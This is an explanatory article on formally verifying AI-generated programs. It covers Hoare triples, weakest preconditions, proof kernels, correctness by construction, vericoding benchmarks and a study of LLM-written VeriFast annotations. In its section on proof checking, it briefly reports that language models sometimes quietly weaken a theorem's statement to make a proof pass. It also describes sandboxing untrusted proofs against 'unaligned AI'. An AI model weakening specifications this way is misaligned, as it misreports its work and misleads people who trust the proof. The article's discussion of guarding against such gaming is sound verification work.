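# Formal verification of AI-generated code: proving finished programs and constructing programs from stated intent

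## What it means to prove that a program is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what a precise description requires. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computers. For most of its history it has been work for specialists, because people had to write the proofs by hand and the proofs were often far longer than the programs. Large language models now write both programs and proofs, which has renewed interest in the subject.

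Most programmers convince themselves that a program works by testing it on some inputs. A proof covers every input that the description allows, including the ones nobody thought to try. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated the difference with a machine at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each took only some tens of microseconds. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is slightly too strong, because if a function has only finitely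 many possible inputs, running it on all of them amounts to a proof. This takes only 256 runs for a function of a single byte, but few useful programs have so few possible inputs.

AI makes the difference between testing and proof matter more, because a model can produce code faster than anyone can read it, and a test suite samples the behaviour of that code as thinly as it sampled the multiplier. The old objection to proof was the amount of work it took. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026), a post by a verification researcher, reports that the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. In February 2026 the same researcher watched a coding agent write a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in four days, where a comparable proof had earlier taken several months by hand. This is one person's account, and the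 agent had the earlier proof to imitate, so we can't infer a general rate from it. It does explain why people who had given up on proof as too much work are reconsidering it.

### Specifications and the Hoare triple

No program is correct in itself. It is correct or incorrect relative to a specification, a statement in a formal language of what the program must do, without saying how. The usual kind has two parts. The precondition states what must hold of the inputs before the program runs, and the postcondition states what must hold of the result afterwards. With P for the precondition, S for the program and Q for the postcondition, one writes

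{P} S {Q}

and reads it: if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true at the end. This is a Hoare triple. If P is false at the start, the triple promises nothing at all.

In the triple {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}, the instruction x := x + 1 increases x by one. Whatever must be true of x after the instruction must be true of x + 1 before it, so the proof replaces x with x + 1 in the postcondition, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1. The triple holds because x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 ≥ 1. This implication, called a verification condition, is a claim about numbers alone, so a person or a machine can check it without knowing anything about programming.

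Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces this method to three papers. In 1949 Alan Turing proposed that a programmer write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, so that a separate checker could verify them one by one. He compared this to checking a long addition, which is much easier if someone has already written down the total of each column. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the idea fully formal for flowcharts. He attached a proposition to each arrow and gave, for each kind of command, the condition under which a true proposition on the way in guarantees a true one on the way out. Two years later Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the method to ordinary program text instead of flowcharts, with an axiom for assignment (the substitution just used) and rules for sequences of instructions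 and for loops. Hoare put the braces around the program, P{S}Q. Later writers put them around the assertions, which lets one insert further assertions between the lines of a program, as Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*.

The words "and S finishes" in the reading above matter because a proof of this kind doesn't show that the program stops. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0; then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. All the variables are non-negative integers. Hoare proved, with no further precondition, that at the end x = r + y × q and r < y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The proof is sound, but if y is 0 the program never stops, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged and y ≤ r stays true.

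Hoare proved partial correctness, which means that if the program finishes, the result is right. Total correctness also requires a guarantee that the program finishes, and for the division program this needs the precondition y > 0. Hoare noted that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. Floyd had already supplied a method, which is to find a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever. In the division program with y > 0, r is such a quantity, since it falls by at least 1 on each pass and never drops below 0. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct with respect to any specification, so a reader told that a program "has a proof" needs to know which of the two properties the proof establishes.

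Present-day tools keep all of this but use different notation. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre rewrote Floyd's examples for the verification tool Why3, where the keyword `requires` introduces the precondition, `ensures` the postcondition and `variant` the decreasing quantity. Preconditions tend to grow when an example on paper becomes a real program. Floyd's first example, which adds up the first n elements of an array, required only that n be a positive integer. Filliâtre's version also requires n to be smaller than the length of the array, because a real program can read past the end.

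### The integer square root

A small task shows what it takes to write a specification down. Given an integer N ≥ 0, find an integer r such that

r² ≤ N < (r+1)².

The precondition is N ≥ 0 and the postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². For N = 10 the answer is r = 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. r = 2 fails because 10 is not less than 9, and r = 4 fails because 16 is more than 10.

The postcondition gives a test for any proposed r, but no method for finding one. It also implies that r is non-negative without stating it, because r² < (r+1)² holds only if 2r + 1 is positive, which for an integer means r ≥ 0. The ranges from r² up to (r+1)² follow one another without gaps or overlaps, so exactly one r passes for each N.

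If the program may change N as well as r, the two instructions N := 0; r := 0 satisfy the triple, since 0 ≤ 0 < 1, and they always finish, but they discard the number whose square root was wanted. The specification must therefore also require the program to leave N unchanged. Working specifications contain many such clauses. Apt and Olderog recount that when Foley and Hoare proved the sorting program Quicksort correct, they described its purpose as putting one stretch of an array in ascending order and leaving the elements on either side untouched.

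### Who checks the proof

Hoare's proof of the division program takes twelve lines for a program of four instructions and a loop test, and he called formal proofs excessively tedious. Because people make mistakes in tedious work, machines do the checking, in two different ways.

One way to prove a program correct is to have a machine find the proof. Floyd foresaw a verifying program that would take a few assertions from the programmer and establish the rest by mechanical theorem-proving. Today an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver usually does this work. It is a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. To show that x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 ≥ 1, the solver looks for a value of x that makes x ≥ 0 true and x + 1 ≥ 1 false. If it rules out every such value, the implication holds. If it finds one, that value is a counterexample and often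 a useful hint about what is wrong with the program. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, so every solver runs out of time or returns no answer on some formulas.

Automated solvers can also be too brittle for proofs about whole programs. Leonardo de Moura created Z3, one of the best-known SMT solvers, which caught thousands of defects at Microsoft. But small edits to the code could break a proof that had worked before, according to slides by the Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit de Moura co-founded. In 2013 he started Lean, a system meant to combine automatic proof with proof written by hand.

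Lean is a proof assistant, as are Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. In a proof assistant somebody writes the proof out and the machine checks it. What the author writes is a script of fairly large steps, such as "argue by induction on n, then simplify". Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes this script from the proof object, the same argument spelled out in the elementary rules of the logic. The proof object may run to several megabytes, but the program that checks it can be small, because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of rules. That small program is the kernel. A proof assistant whose proofs a small independent program can check in this way meets what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath system of 1967 came with such a checker. (Isabelle gets a similar protection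 by another route: it need not store the proof object, but only its kernel's own functions can create a theorem.)

It follows that one need not trust the proof's author. The search for a proof can involve buggy software, lucky guesses or a language model that has misunderstood the problem. If the result is wrong, the kernel rejects it and only time is lost. If the kernel accepts it, how the author found it doesn't matter. ammkrn adds in *What is the kernel?* that Lean's kernel is small enough that several other developers have written their own, with versions in Rust and in Lean itself alongside the reference kernel in C++. Comparing their results is a good way to find bugs in kernels, because when two disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Not having to trust the author also made the researcher's four-day experiment workable. The agent wrote a piece of proof, ran the checker, read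 the error message and tried again, sometimes for hours with nobody watching.

A machine-checked proof still requires trust in whatever checks it. If the checker is a kernel, one has to trust only a small program. A tool such as Dafny turns an annotated program into formulas and hands them to an SMT solver, so one must normally trust both the translation and the whole solver. The Lean FRO slides call the part of Dafny that one must trust "vast". The slides are describing a competitor to Lean, but the difference in size is real.

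A kernel also does not check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. zoep reports that language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove, and a kernel will accept a correct proof of the weaker statement. *The Lean Language Reference*, Lean's manual, sets out a procedure for the worst cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI". The person who wants the proof writes the theorem statement in an environment they trust. A tool called comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, so that hostile code cannot reach the rest of the machine. It exports the proof and replays it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both.

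### Intent, specification, code and proof

The intent is what a person wants the program to do, expressed in ordinary language and not quite complete. For example, a request for "the square root of N as a whole number" leaves open whether to round down or to the nearest whole number. Both give 3 for N = 10, but for N = 8 rounding down gives 2 and rounding to the nearest gives 3. The specification above requires 2, since 4 ≤ 8 < 9, whether or not that is what the person wanted. The code is the program that computes r, and many different programs can meet the same specification. The proof is the argument that a particular program meets it.

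A proof of correctness shows only that the code meets its specification. Hoare noted that the proof applies to the running program only if the language implementation obeys the axioms used in the proof, and he hoped that people would one day prove compilers and hardware correct too. They have begun to do this for compilers. For example, CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof in Rocq.

No proof can establish that a specification matches the user's intent, because an intent is not a formula. In 1969 Hoare said that his method applies *if* the user's intentions can be described rigorously. In *Retrospective* (2009), he wrote more bluntly that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself. He also wrote that setting proof against testing had been his "basic mistake", since the two support each other. This is partly because a test can check code against intent without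 going through the specification. A user who enters 8 and sees 2 when they expected 3 has found a mismatch between code and intent that no proof would have exposed.

An example from the Lean FRO slides includes all four artefacts. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean and proved that, for any data within a given size limit, compressing and then decompressing it with the Lean version returns exactly the original data. This guarantee is valuable, but a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged could also satisfy it, given a matching decompressor, because the theorem does not cover the size of the compressed output. The Lean version also passed zlib's test suite, which is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

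## Three orders in which specification, code and proof can be produced

The work on zlib started with an existing C program, followed by a theorem about it and then a proof. Somebody could instead have written the theorem first and then looked for a program that satisfied it. The finished files wouldn't show which order was used, but the order determines what the person or model doing the work has to find and when mistakes come to light.

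Post-hoc verification typically goes from code to specification to proof. Suppose a programmer computes the integer square root of N by setting r to 0 and adding 1 to r as long as (r+1)² ≤ N. Somebody then writes the postcondition r² ≤ N < (r+1)² and tries to prove it. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here r² ≤ N is enough. It is true at the start because 0 ≤ N, and each pass keeps it true because the loop adds 1 to r only when (r+1)² ≤ N. The loop stops when (r+1)² > N, which is the other half of the postcondition. The invariant isn't in the program, so whoever writes the proof has to find it.

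Correctness by construction starts from the specification and interleaves code and proof. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version. It begins with a Hoare triple {P} S {Q} in which S is a hole, meaning code not yet written. (Unlike Hoare's original, this triple also requires S to terminate.) The programmer fills the hole with a little code, which may contain smaller holes with their own preconditions and postconditions, and checks a side condition that guarantees the code fits the hole's specification. When no holes remain, the program and its proof are complete. For the square root, the programmer would first choose r² ≤ N and then look for a loop that preserves it.

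Vericoding also starts from the specification, but the model completes both the code and the proof before each check. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) coined the word for having a language model write verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. In the benchmark, the model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the code and proof, and fills all the gaps at once. For the square root, it would submit the loop and the invariant together. A script looks for known ways of cheating, and then Dafny, Lean or Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) checks the whole file. If the file fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with a limit of five attempts on most tasks.

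### Two separate changes

The two alternatives to post-hoc verification involve two separate changes. One is to write the specification before the code. The other is to prove each part of the program as soon as it exists, instead of proving the whole at the end. A method can make either change without the other, so describing both alternatives as moving the proof earlier obscures the difference.

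| Way of working | Specification before code? | Each part proved as it is made? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc verification | No | No |
| Vericoding | Yes | No |
| Writing a function, then specifying and proving it before starting the next | No | Yes |
| Correctness by construction | Yes | Yes |

Working function by function has no common name, though *Traits for Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022) cites a related proposal for "modular and incremental" post-hoc verification. This approach lets a programmer catch a faulty function before other functions depend on it. But each specification still comes after its code, and a specification written by reading the code may just record the code's mistakes. In vericoding, the specification comes first, so it can't copy mistakes from the code, but a wrong decision in the first line of code may go unnoticed until the checker rejects the entire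 file.

The proof can also come earlier or later, depending on the size of the parts being proved. The classic rules for correctness by construction add one programming construct at a time, such as an assignment or a loop. Runge and colleagues found this too rigid and added a rule that lets the programmer fill a hole with a block of code and prove the whole block at once. In their example, a program that finds the largest element of a list, one such block replaces three applications of the classic rules. The block could in principle contain the entire program. The method would then have a single proof at the end and would differ from post-hoc verification only in its early specification.

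### Dijkstra's argument

Over several texts between 1968 and 1972, Dijkstra built up the best-known case for developing program and proof together. Only some of its premises are about human labour.

In the earliest text, *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Dijkstra asked how to get from a specification to an algorithm that meets it. Floyd and others had asked how to prove that a given algorithm meets a given specification. Dijkstra thought his question was more useful because "as a rule, we have to construct the algorithm as well". This reason applies whether a person or a machine writes the program, but it doesn't apply to the enormous amount of code that already exists.

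Dijkstra's example was a buffer into which one process puts portions of data while another takes them out. The two run at unknown speeds, and the consumer must never take a portion from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduced a variable n for the number of portions in the buffer, which turned the requirement into n ≥ 0. Adding a portion changes n to n + 1, which is always safe because if n ≥ 0 then n + 1 ≥ 0. Removing a portion changes n to n − 1, which is safe only if n ≥ 1. The program therefore has to make the consumer wait when n = 0, and only then. Dijkstra found this condition by trying to prove that n ≥ 0 would always hold in a program he had not finished. The remaining steps were less transparent, and he admitted that the final version still seemed to several early readers to come out of a magician's box.

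Dijkstra also conceded that he had done little more than spell out what a competent programmer already does "intuitively and unconsciously". In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he compared a programmer who finds a simple loop obviously correct to someone who relies on a theorem after forgetting its proof. If that is right, programmers have the reasons for each step in their heads as they write the code, and recording them then should take less work than reconstructing them later. The argument depends on this last inference, although Dijkstra left it mostly implicit. Its premise is about human minds, and a language model may or may not resemble them in this respect.

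Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, written in July 1970, adds that proving things about arbitrary finished programs often takes an excessive amount of reasoning. The amount depends largely on whether the cases in the proof add up or multiply. Dijkstra's example was the instruction "if x < 0 then x := -x", which a reader can treat as two cases or as the single action "replace x by its absolute value". A program with twenty such choices in a row has 2²⁰ possible routes through it, more than a million. If each choice has a description that covers both of its branches, there are only forty cases to check. A programmer who has the proof in mind can make sure that such descriptions exist, but someone who receives the finished program may find that they don't. Dijkstra meant excessive for a person, but the multiplication of cases is a property of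 the program, so an automatic prover can run into it too.

The difficulty is now often described as finding assertions to fit existing code. This wording comes from *Beyond Structured Programming* (van Emden, 2018) and describes the square root example well. Dijkstra's own complaint in 1970 was about the amount of reasoning.

He concluded that a programmer who leaves the proof until last can expect "severe troubles", while one who writes it along with the program will produce both with less effort than the program alone would have taken. He gave no measurements or worked example to support this strong claim, and he acknowledged that he might be the person most taken in by his own propaganda.

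Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, turned the conclusion into a procedure in which the programmer first asks what a convincing proof would look like, then writes a program that satisfies its requirements. The reasons he added there were almost entirely about labour. He argued that a proof after the fact would only increase "the poor programmer's burden", and that brainpower was by far the scarcest resource. He wanted nobody to write a loop without stating its invariant and proving that it terminates. Enforcing such a rule mechanically seemed to require an automatic theorem prover, and he knew of no adequate one, so programmers would have to discipline themselves. These premises describe the programmers and tools of 1972, so a language model with an SMT solver is most likely to invalidate them.

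Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* contains a small piece of evidence. One routine puts a mark at position x on a line of print and fills any gap before it with spaces. Dijkstra's first version placed the mark and then checked whether there was a gap to fill. He showed it to at least five audiences. Two months later, while thinking about correctness proofs, he saw that it was simpler to extend the line with spaces until it included position x and then place the mark. He called the original "lousy coding". Thinking about proof improved a program that already existed, so the episode supports proof as a guide to good code more than any particular order.

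The advice also leads to what van Emden (2018), in *Correct by construction*, calls a chicken-and-egg situation, because the programmer has to develop a proof for a program that doesn't exist yet. Van Emden avoids this by starting with a partially correct program, which may handle very few inputs but never gives a wrong answer. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, he starts with a program that succeeds only if the numbers are equal, in which case either one is the answer. He then adds steps for the other cases, each with its own small proof.

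A programmer can start proving a program correct from a specification that is exact but incomplete. Dijkstra made this point in 1970 in reply to another objection, that a proof requires knowing exactly what the program must do, which people rarely know in practice. For example, someone who wants a program to compute the square root of N may not have decided what should happen when N is negative. The requirement for N ≥ 0 can still be exact, so the programmer can prove that part and add the rest later.

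Chandoo (2018), in *A Systematic Approach to Programming*, agrees with Dijkstra that a proof after the fact does not help with writing the program, but thinks that proving during programming makes matters worse. The paper's example is a program that takes any map drawn on a flat sheet and always answers "yes, four colours are enough to tell neighbouring countries apart". The program is correct, but proving it correct means proving the four colour theorem. Chandoo concludes that such proofs belong to the design of the algorithm, which should come before programming. However, the example counts against every order equally, because anyone who wants a proof of that program has to prove the theorem at some point. Dijkstra had said in 1968 that by "derive" he did not mean anything automatic, and that non-trivial programs take mathematical invention. Chandoo's separation does add a possible order,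 in which the proof of the algorithm comes before any code, but it leaves open whether the code then implements the algorithm faithfully.

### Borderline cases

A programmer who writes Dafny annotations while coding could be following either of the older orders. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, classes Dafny and Verus as auto-active verifiers, in which the user guides the SMT solver with hints in the program text. For the square root loop, the hint would be `invariant r*r <= N`. The programmer is following correctness by construction, except for its formal rules, if they write the contract first, state the invariant before the loop body, and run the verifier every few lines. Writing the whole program and then adding annotations until the verifier accepts it is post-hoc verification. Dafny accepts the same file in both cases. *Traits for Correct-by-Construction Programming*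 similarly says that its method can verify the same programs as post-hoc verification and adds only an explicit way of constructing them.

A type checker that rejects wrong code as somebody writes it makes both changes, but often with a very weak specification. An ordinary type might require only that the square root program take an integer and return an integer, and a program that always returns 0 satisfies that. Richer types can include conditions such as r² ≤ N < (r+1)². Graham-Lengrand, in *SYSERTSKITE*, proposes a checker for such types that works while a language model is writing. At each step it removes the tokens (words or fragments of words) that it can tell would never lead to a correct program. His toy task requires a sequence of 1,000 instructions, with two options at each step, one of which crashes the program. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences works, but a checker that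 removes the crashing instruction at every step leaves the model only that sequence. This is correctness by construction relative to what the types express, and it partly achieves the mechanical enforcement that Dijkstra thought out of reach. The checker won't recognise every dead end in advance, though, so a token that it allows is not yet proved right.

A model is vericoding if it starts from a specification and writes both the code and the proof, even if it does so by retrying whole programs until one verifies. It may think of the invariant before the loop, as Dijkstra recommended, but the checker confirms nothing until the file is complete. Bursuc and colleagues let the model change the code between attempts to make the proof easier, so the proof does influence the program. Two other benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, require the model to finish the code before it starts the proof. If the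 model receives finished code and only has to add annotations, the same loop of attempts and error messages is post-hoc verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) accordingly lists Dafny benchmarks for local annotation and repair separately from those for end-to-end vericoding.

Graham-Lengrand doubts that retrying complete programs will converge, because the number of possible programs remains huge at every attempt. This is too pessimistic for his toy task if the checker reports where the first crash occurred. The other instruction must then belong there, so at most 1,000 repairs are enough. Error messages from real verifiers are often less informative.

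Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1997 paper of that name, lets someone run a program from a source they don't trust. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may touch only certain parts of memory. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's machine uses the program and the policy to compute the formula that has to hold, checks that the proof establishes it, and only then runs the program. The scheme fits none of the three orders because it leaves the order to the sender, who may have written the program years before the policy existed and proved it afterwards, or may have used a compiler that generates code and proof together. The recipient can't tell which, and the check is the same either way. Bursuc and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any Dafny or Verus file in which code and proof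 are interleaved.

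## Proving a program after it is written

The square root program from the previous section is short enough to prove in full:

r := 0; while (r+1)² ≤ N do r := r+1

Suppose somebody wrote it years ago and left no explanation. The precondition is N ≥ 0 and the postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r+1)², as before. The invariant r² ≤ N is enough to show that the result is right if the loop stops. Showing that the loop does stop also takes r ≥ 0, so the full invariant is

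r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ N.

This turns the question about the program into three verification conditions:

- Start: if N ≥ 0, then 0 ≥ 0 and 0² ≤ N.
- Pass: if r ≥ 0, r² ≤ N and (r+1)² ≤ N, then r+1 ≥ 0 and (r+1)² ≤ N.
- Exit: if r ≥ 0, r² ≤ N and (r+1)² > N, then r² ≤ N < (r+1)².

The start condition is immediate. In the pass condition, r+1 ≥ 0 follows from r ≥ 0, and (r+1)² ≤ N is the loop test. The conclusion of the exit condition repeats its assumptions. None of the three formulas contains a loop, but together they cover any number of passes, so the same proof works for N = 10, which takes 3 passes, and for N = 1,000,000, which takes 1,000.

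The loop terminates because each pass lowers N − r² by at least 1, and the quantity can't fall below 0 because r² ≤ N. A pass changes it to N − (r+1)², a drop of 2r + 1, which is at least 1 because r ≥ 0. For N = 10, the quantity goes 10, 9, 6, 1, and then the loop stops. The argument would fail without r ≥ 0, since a pass starting from r = −3, for example, would raise the quantity from N − 9 to N − 4.

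### Weakest preconditions and the search for an invariant

A verifier computes conditions like these by working backwards through the program. For an instruction S and a postcondition Q, it computes the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that S finishes with Q true. Dijkstra named this the weakest precondition in the 1970s and wrote it wp(S, Q). Code without loops needs only a few rules:

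- Assignment: wp(x := e, Q) is Q with e in place of x.
- Sequence: wp(S; T, Q) is wp(S, wp(T, Q)).
- Choice: wp(if B then S else T, Q) requires wp(S, Q) when B is true and wp(T, Q) when B is false.

The assignment rule produced the conclusion of the pass condition above, the invariant with r+1 in place of r. The choice rule handles Dijkstra's example "if x < 0 then x := -x". For the postcondition x ≥ 0, it requires −x ≥ 0 when x < 0 and x ≥ 0 when x is not negative. Both conditions always hold, so the weakest precondition is "true" and the instruction establishes the postcondition from any starting state. To prove a triple {P} S {Q}, the tool computes wp(S, Q) and uses a solver to check whether P implies wp(S, Q).

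This routine doesn't work for loops because the number of passes isn't known in advance. Take the square root loop at some point where r ≥ 0. It will stop with the right answer after no further passes if r² ≤ N < (r+1)², after exactly one if (r+1)² ≤ N < (r+2)², after exactly two if (r+2)² ≤ N < (r+3)², and so on forever. The weakest precondition is this infinite list of conditions joined by "or". Because the ranges follow one another without gaps, the list simplifies to r² ≤ N, which is the invariant. The rules don't supply this simplification, and no algorithm can supply one for every program, because most interesting verification problems are undecidable once a program can use unbounded integers or memory (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*).

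Plausible guesses at an invariant can fail in several ways. The postcondition is strong enough but false at the start, since for N = 10 and r = 0 it would require 10 < 1. The statement r ≤ N is true at the start and every pass preserves it, but it is too weak at the exit because it allows r = 5 for N = 10, and 5² is more than 10. The statement r ≠ −1 is true throughout every real run, but we can't prove that a pass preserves it, because a pass from r = −2 would lead to −1. No real run reaches −2, but the proof of a pass can use only what the invariant states. An invariant therefore has to be true, strong enough to imply the result, and strong enough to prove that each pass preserves it.

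### Tools that start from finished code

The available tools differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to people.

| Kind of tool | Input | What success establishes | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checkers (CBMC for C, Kani for Rust) | Code with assertions and a limit on loop passes | No violation within the limit | Searches all executions up to the limit | Write assertions and choose the limit |
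| Auto-active verifiers (Dafny, Verus, Frama-C, VeriFast, SPARK, Why3) | Code with contracts and annotations | The code meets its contracts on every allowed input | Computes verification conditions and sends them to a solver | Write contracts, invariants and lemmas |
| Proof assistants (Rocq, Isabelle, Lean) | A formal model of the code and a theorem about it | Whatever the theorem states | Checks each step and fills in small ones | Write the argument |

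A bounded model checker needs no invariant. It copies the loop body a fixed number of times and searches for an input that violates an assertion. A limit of 10 passes covers the square root program for every N up to 120. Covering every value of a signed 32-bit C integer would take a limit of 46,340.

The C version has a bug near the top of that range. When r reaches 46,340, the loop test computes 46,341², or 2,147,488,281, which exceeds the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647. C leaves the result undefined. A model checker limited to 10 passes through the loop would not reach this case. An auto-active verifier that models C's integers would require a proof that the multiplication stays in range, and that proof would fail no matter how many passes it takes to reach the overflow.

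Within their limits, bounded model checkers are good at finding bugs in small programs. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026), a language model translated 103 buggy Python programs for two tools. CBMC produced correct counterexamples for 65 of them. Dafny, which had to prove that some input violates the specification, produced them for 47. On correct programs, CBMC raised 7 false alarms and Dafny raised 6.

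The reliability of auto-active verifiers depends on the formulas they generate. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from the verification company Galois, notes that Amazon Web Services runs an SMT solver a billion times a day to check access controls for its storage service. Those queries use a simple logical language, but proofs about programs often need statements about all elements of an array or all lists. The solver then has to guess which instances to try, and its guesses depend on the exact form of the query. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof fail, and that verified code in Amazon's Dafny projects stopped verifying after small, unrelated edits. In Amazon's verified authorization engine, the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

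A proof assistant avoids this by letting people spell out the argument in as much detail as needed. It can also express theorems that the other tools can't handle, such as that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. However, somebody has to find and write the argument.

### The cost before language models

The standard measure of that effort is seL4, an operating system kernel whose proof a team completed in Isabelle in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. Design, documentation, code and proof took about 25 person-years. The proof alone took 20, the figure zoep cites, including about 9 for tools and libraries. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about a newer operating system that runs on seL4, counts only about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of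 code, probably because it leaves out most of the tool-building.

The proof that seL4's C code meets its specification ran to about 165,000 lines, or roughly 19 lines of proof for each line of C. In the larger of the proof's two main stages, the team spent about 80% of its effort establishing invariants, which are properties of the whole kernel state that every system call has to preserve. One such invariant is that every reference in use points to an object of the expected type.

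CompCert took less work, but it still required 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years, according to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011). Donaldson describes a 42,000-line version in which 6,000 lines were the compiler, 4,000 defined what programs in each of its languages mean, and 32,000 were the proof.

Proving an arbitrary finished program of the same size would probably take more work than either project did. The seL4 team changed the kernel to make the proof easier. Leroy wrote the CompCert compiler with proof in mind from the beginning, using Coq both to program it and to prove it correct, as he explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. Someone who inherits old code may not be free to adapt it for proof.

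Changing a program after it has been verified also requires more proof work. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, it changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. The change broke properties that many other parts of the proof relied on. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this problem in a 1979 critique that Donaldson quotes. They argued that real programs keep changing, and that there is no reason to expect verifying a modified program to be easier than verifying the original.

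A study of the seL4 proofs and other large developments suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If that holds, splitting a system into ten independent parts, each with a tenth of the specification, would cut the total proof to about a tenth of its length. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* argues for building operating systems from small modules with narrow interfaces for this reason. This approach is of little help with a finished program whose parts all depend on one another.

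Verification found 144 bugs in the C code of seL4, on top of the 16 that testing and early use had found before verification began in earnest.

### Models that fill in the annotations

Given finished code and its contract, a language model can add the invariants, assertions and lemmas that an auto-active verifier leaves people to write. For the square root loop in Dafny, the missing lines would be `invariant r >= 0 && r*r <= N` and `decreases N - r*r`. The verifier then checks the annotated file and rejects any wrong invariant, so a wrong invariant does no harm. This protection holds only if the model leaves the code and the contract unchanged and adds no assumptions that the verifier accepts without proof.

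Early systems used the model for narrow tasks. Laurel (2025), for instance, used it only to write helper assertions, the intermediate facts that a Dafny proof sometimes needs before the solver can finish it. Nearly all of this work concerned verifiers such as Dafny, Frama-C and Verus. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined VeriFast, which needs many more annotations than those tools.

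VeriFast verifies C programs that build lists, trees and other structures out of pointers. Its contracts use separation logic, which describes the memory a function may access and tracks which parts are distinct. One of the study's examples appends a node to the end of a list. The function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotation beyond its contract. Its loop invariant has to describe the list up to the current node, the current node itself and the list after it. The programmer also has to mark where VeriFast should replace a phrase such as "a list starts here" with its definition ("open") and where it should reverse the replacement ("close").

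The study used 303 functions from 60 C programs. Most came from VeriFast's public repository, so a model could have seen the answers in training. To guard against this, the researchers wrote 45 new functions. They prepared each function in three forms: one with an English description of the intended behaviour, one with a formal contract, and one that added further details VeriFast needs, such as limits on integers. After pilot tests of eight prompting methods and ten models, they chose three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) and one prompting method, which supplied relevant passages from the VeriFast tutorial.

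Of the 2,727 outputs, 855 (31.4%) passed VeriFast. The pass rate was 24.6% for requests in English, 29.5% for those with a formal contract and 39.9% for the most detailed version. The rate varied more with the kind of code. It was 51.2% for functions with fairly simple use of memory, but only 11.4% for functions with loops. Even for Gemini, the best of the three models, the rate on loops was only 21.4%.

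The models rarely changed what the program was supposed to do. At least two of the researchers compared each output with its input and found that 91% kept the code's behaviour and 92% kept or strengthened the contract. The contract figure is a little high, because a stronger precondition excludes inputs and so can weaken what the contract guarantees. Still, most failures came from incomplete proofs of the intended behaviour.

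The researchers repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Of these, 71% were annotations that were logically sound but not enough for VeriFast to complete the proof, 23% were syntax or type errors, and 6% were logic errors. Adding, deleting or moving simple annotations such as "open" and "close" could fix nearly half of all the errors. VeriFast's option for generating these annotations automatically would have fixed 39.4% of the open and close errors.

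Loop invariants accounted for only 61 of the errors, but few of the sampled functions had loops, so the low count is weak evidence against the idea that finding invariants is the hard step. Of those 61 errors, 25 were errors of logic, a far higher share than for any other common kind of annotation. GPT-4o made 18 of the 25, Claude 7 and Gemini none. Simple annotations such as "open" and "close" produced 767 errors, of which only 38 were errors of logic. The strongest model's errors were mostly in the bookkeeping that VeriFast requires.

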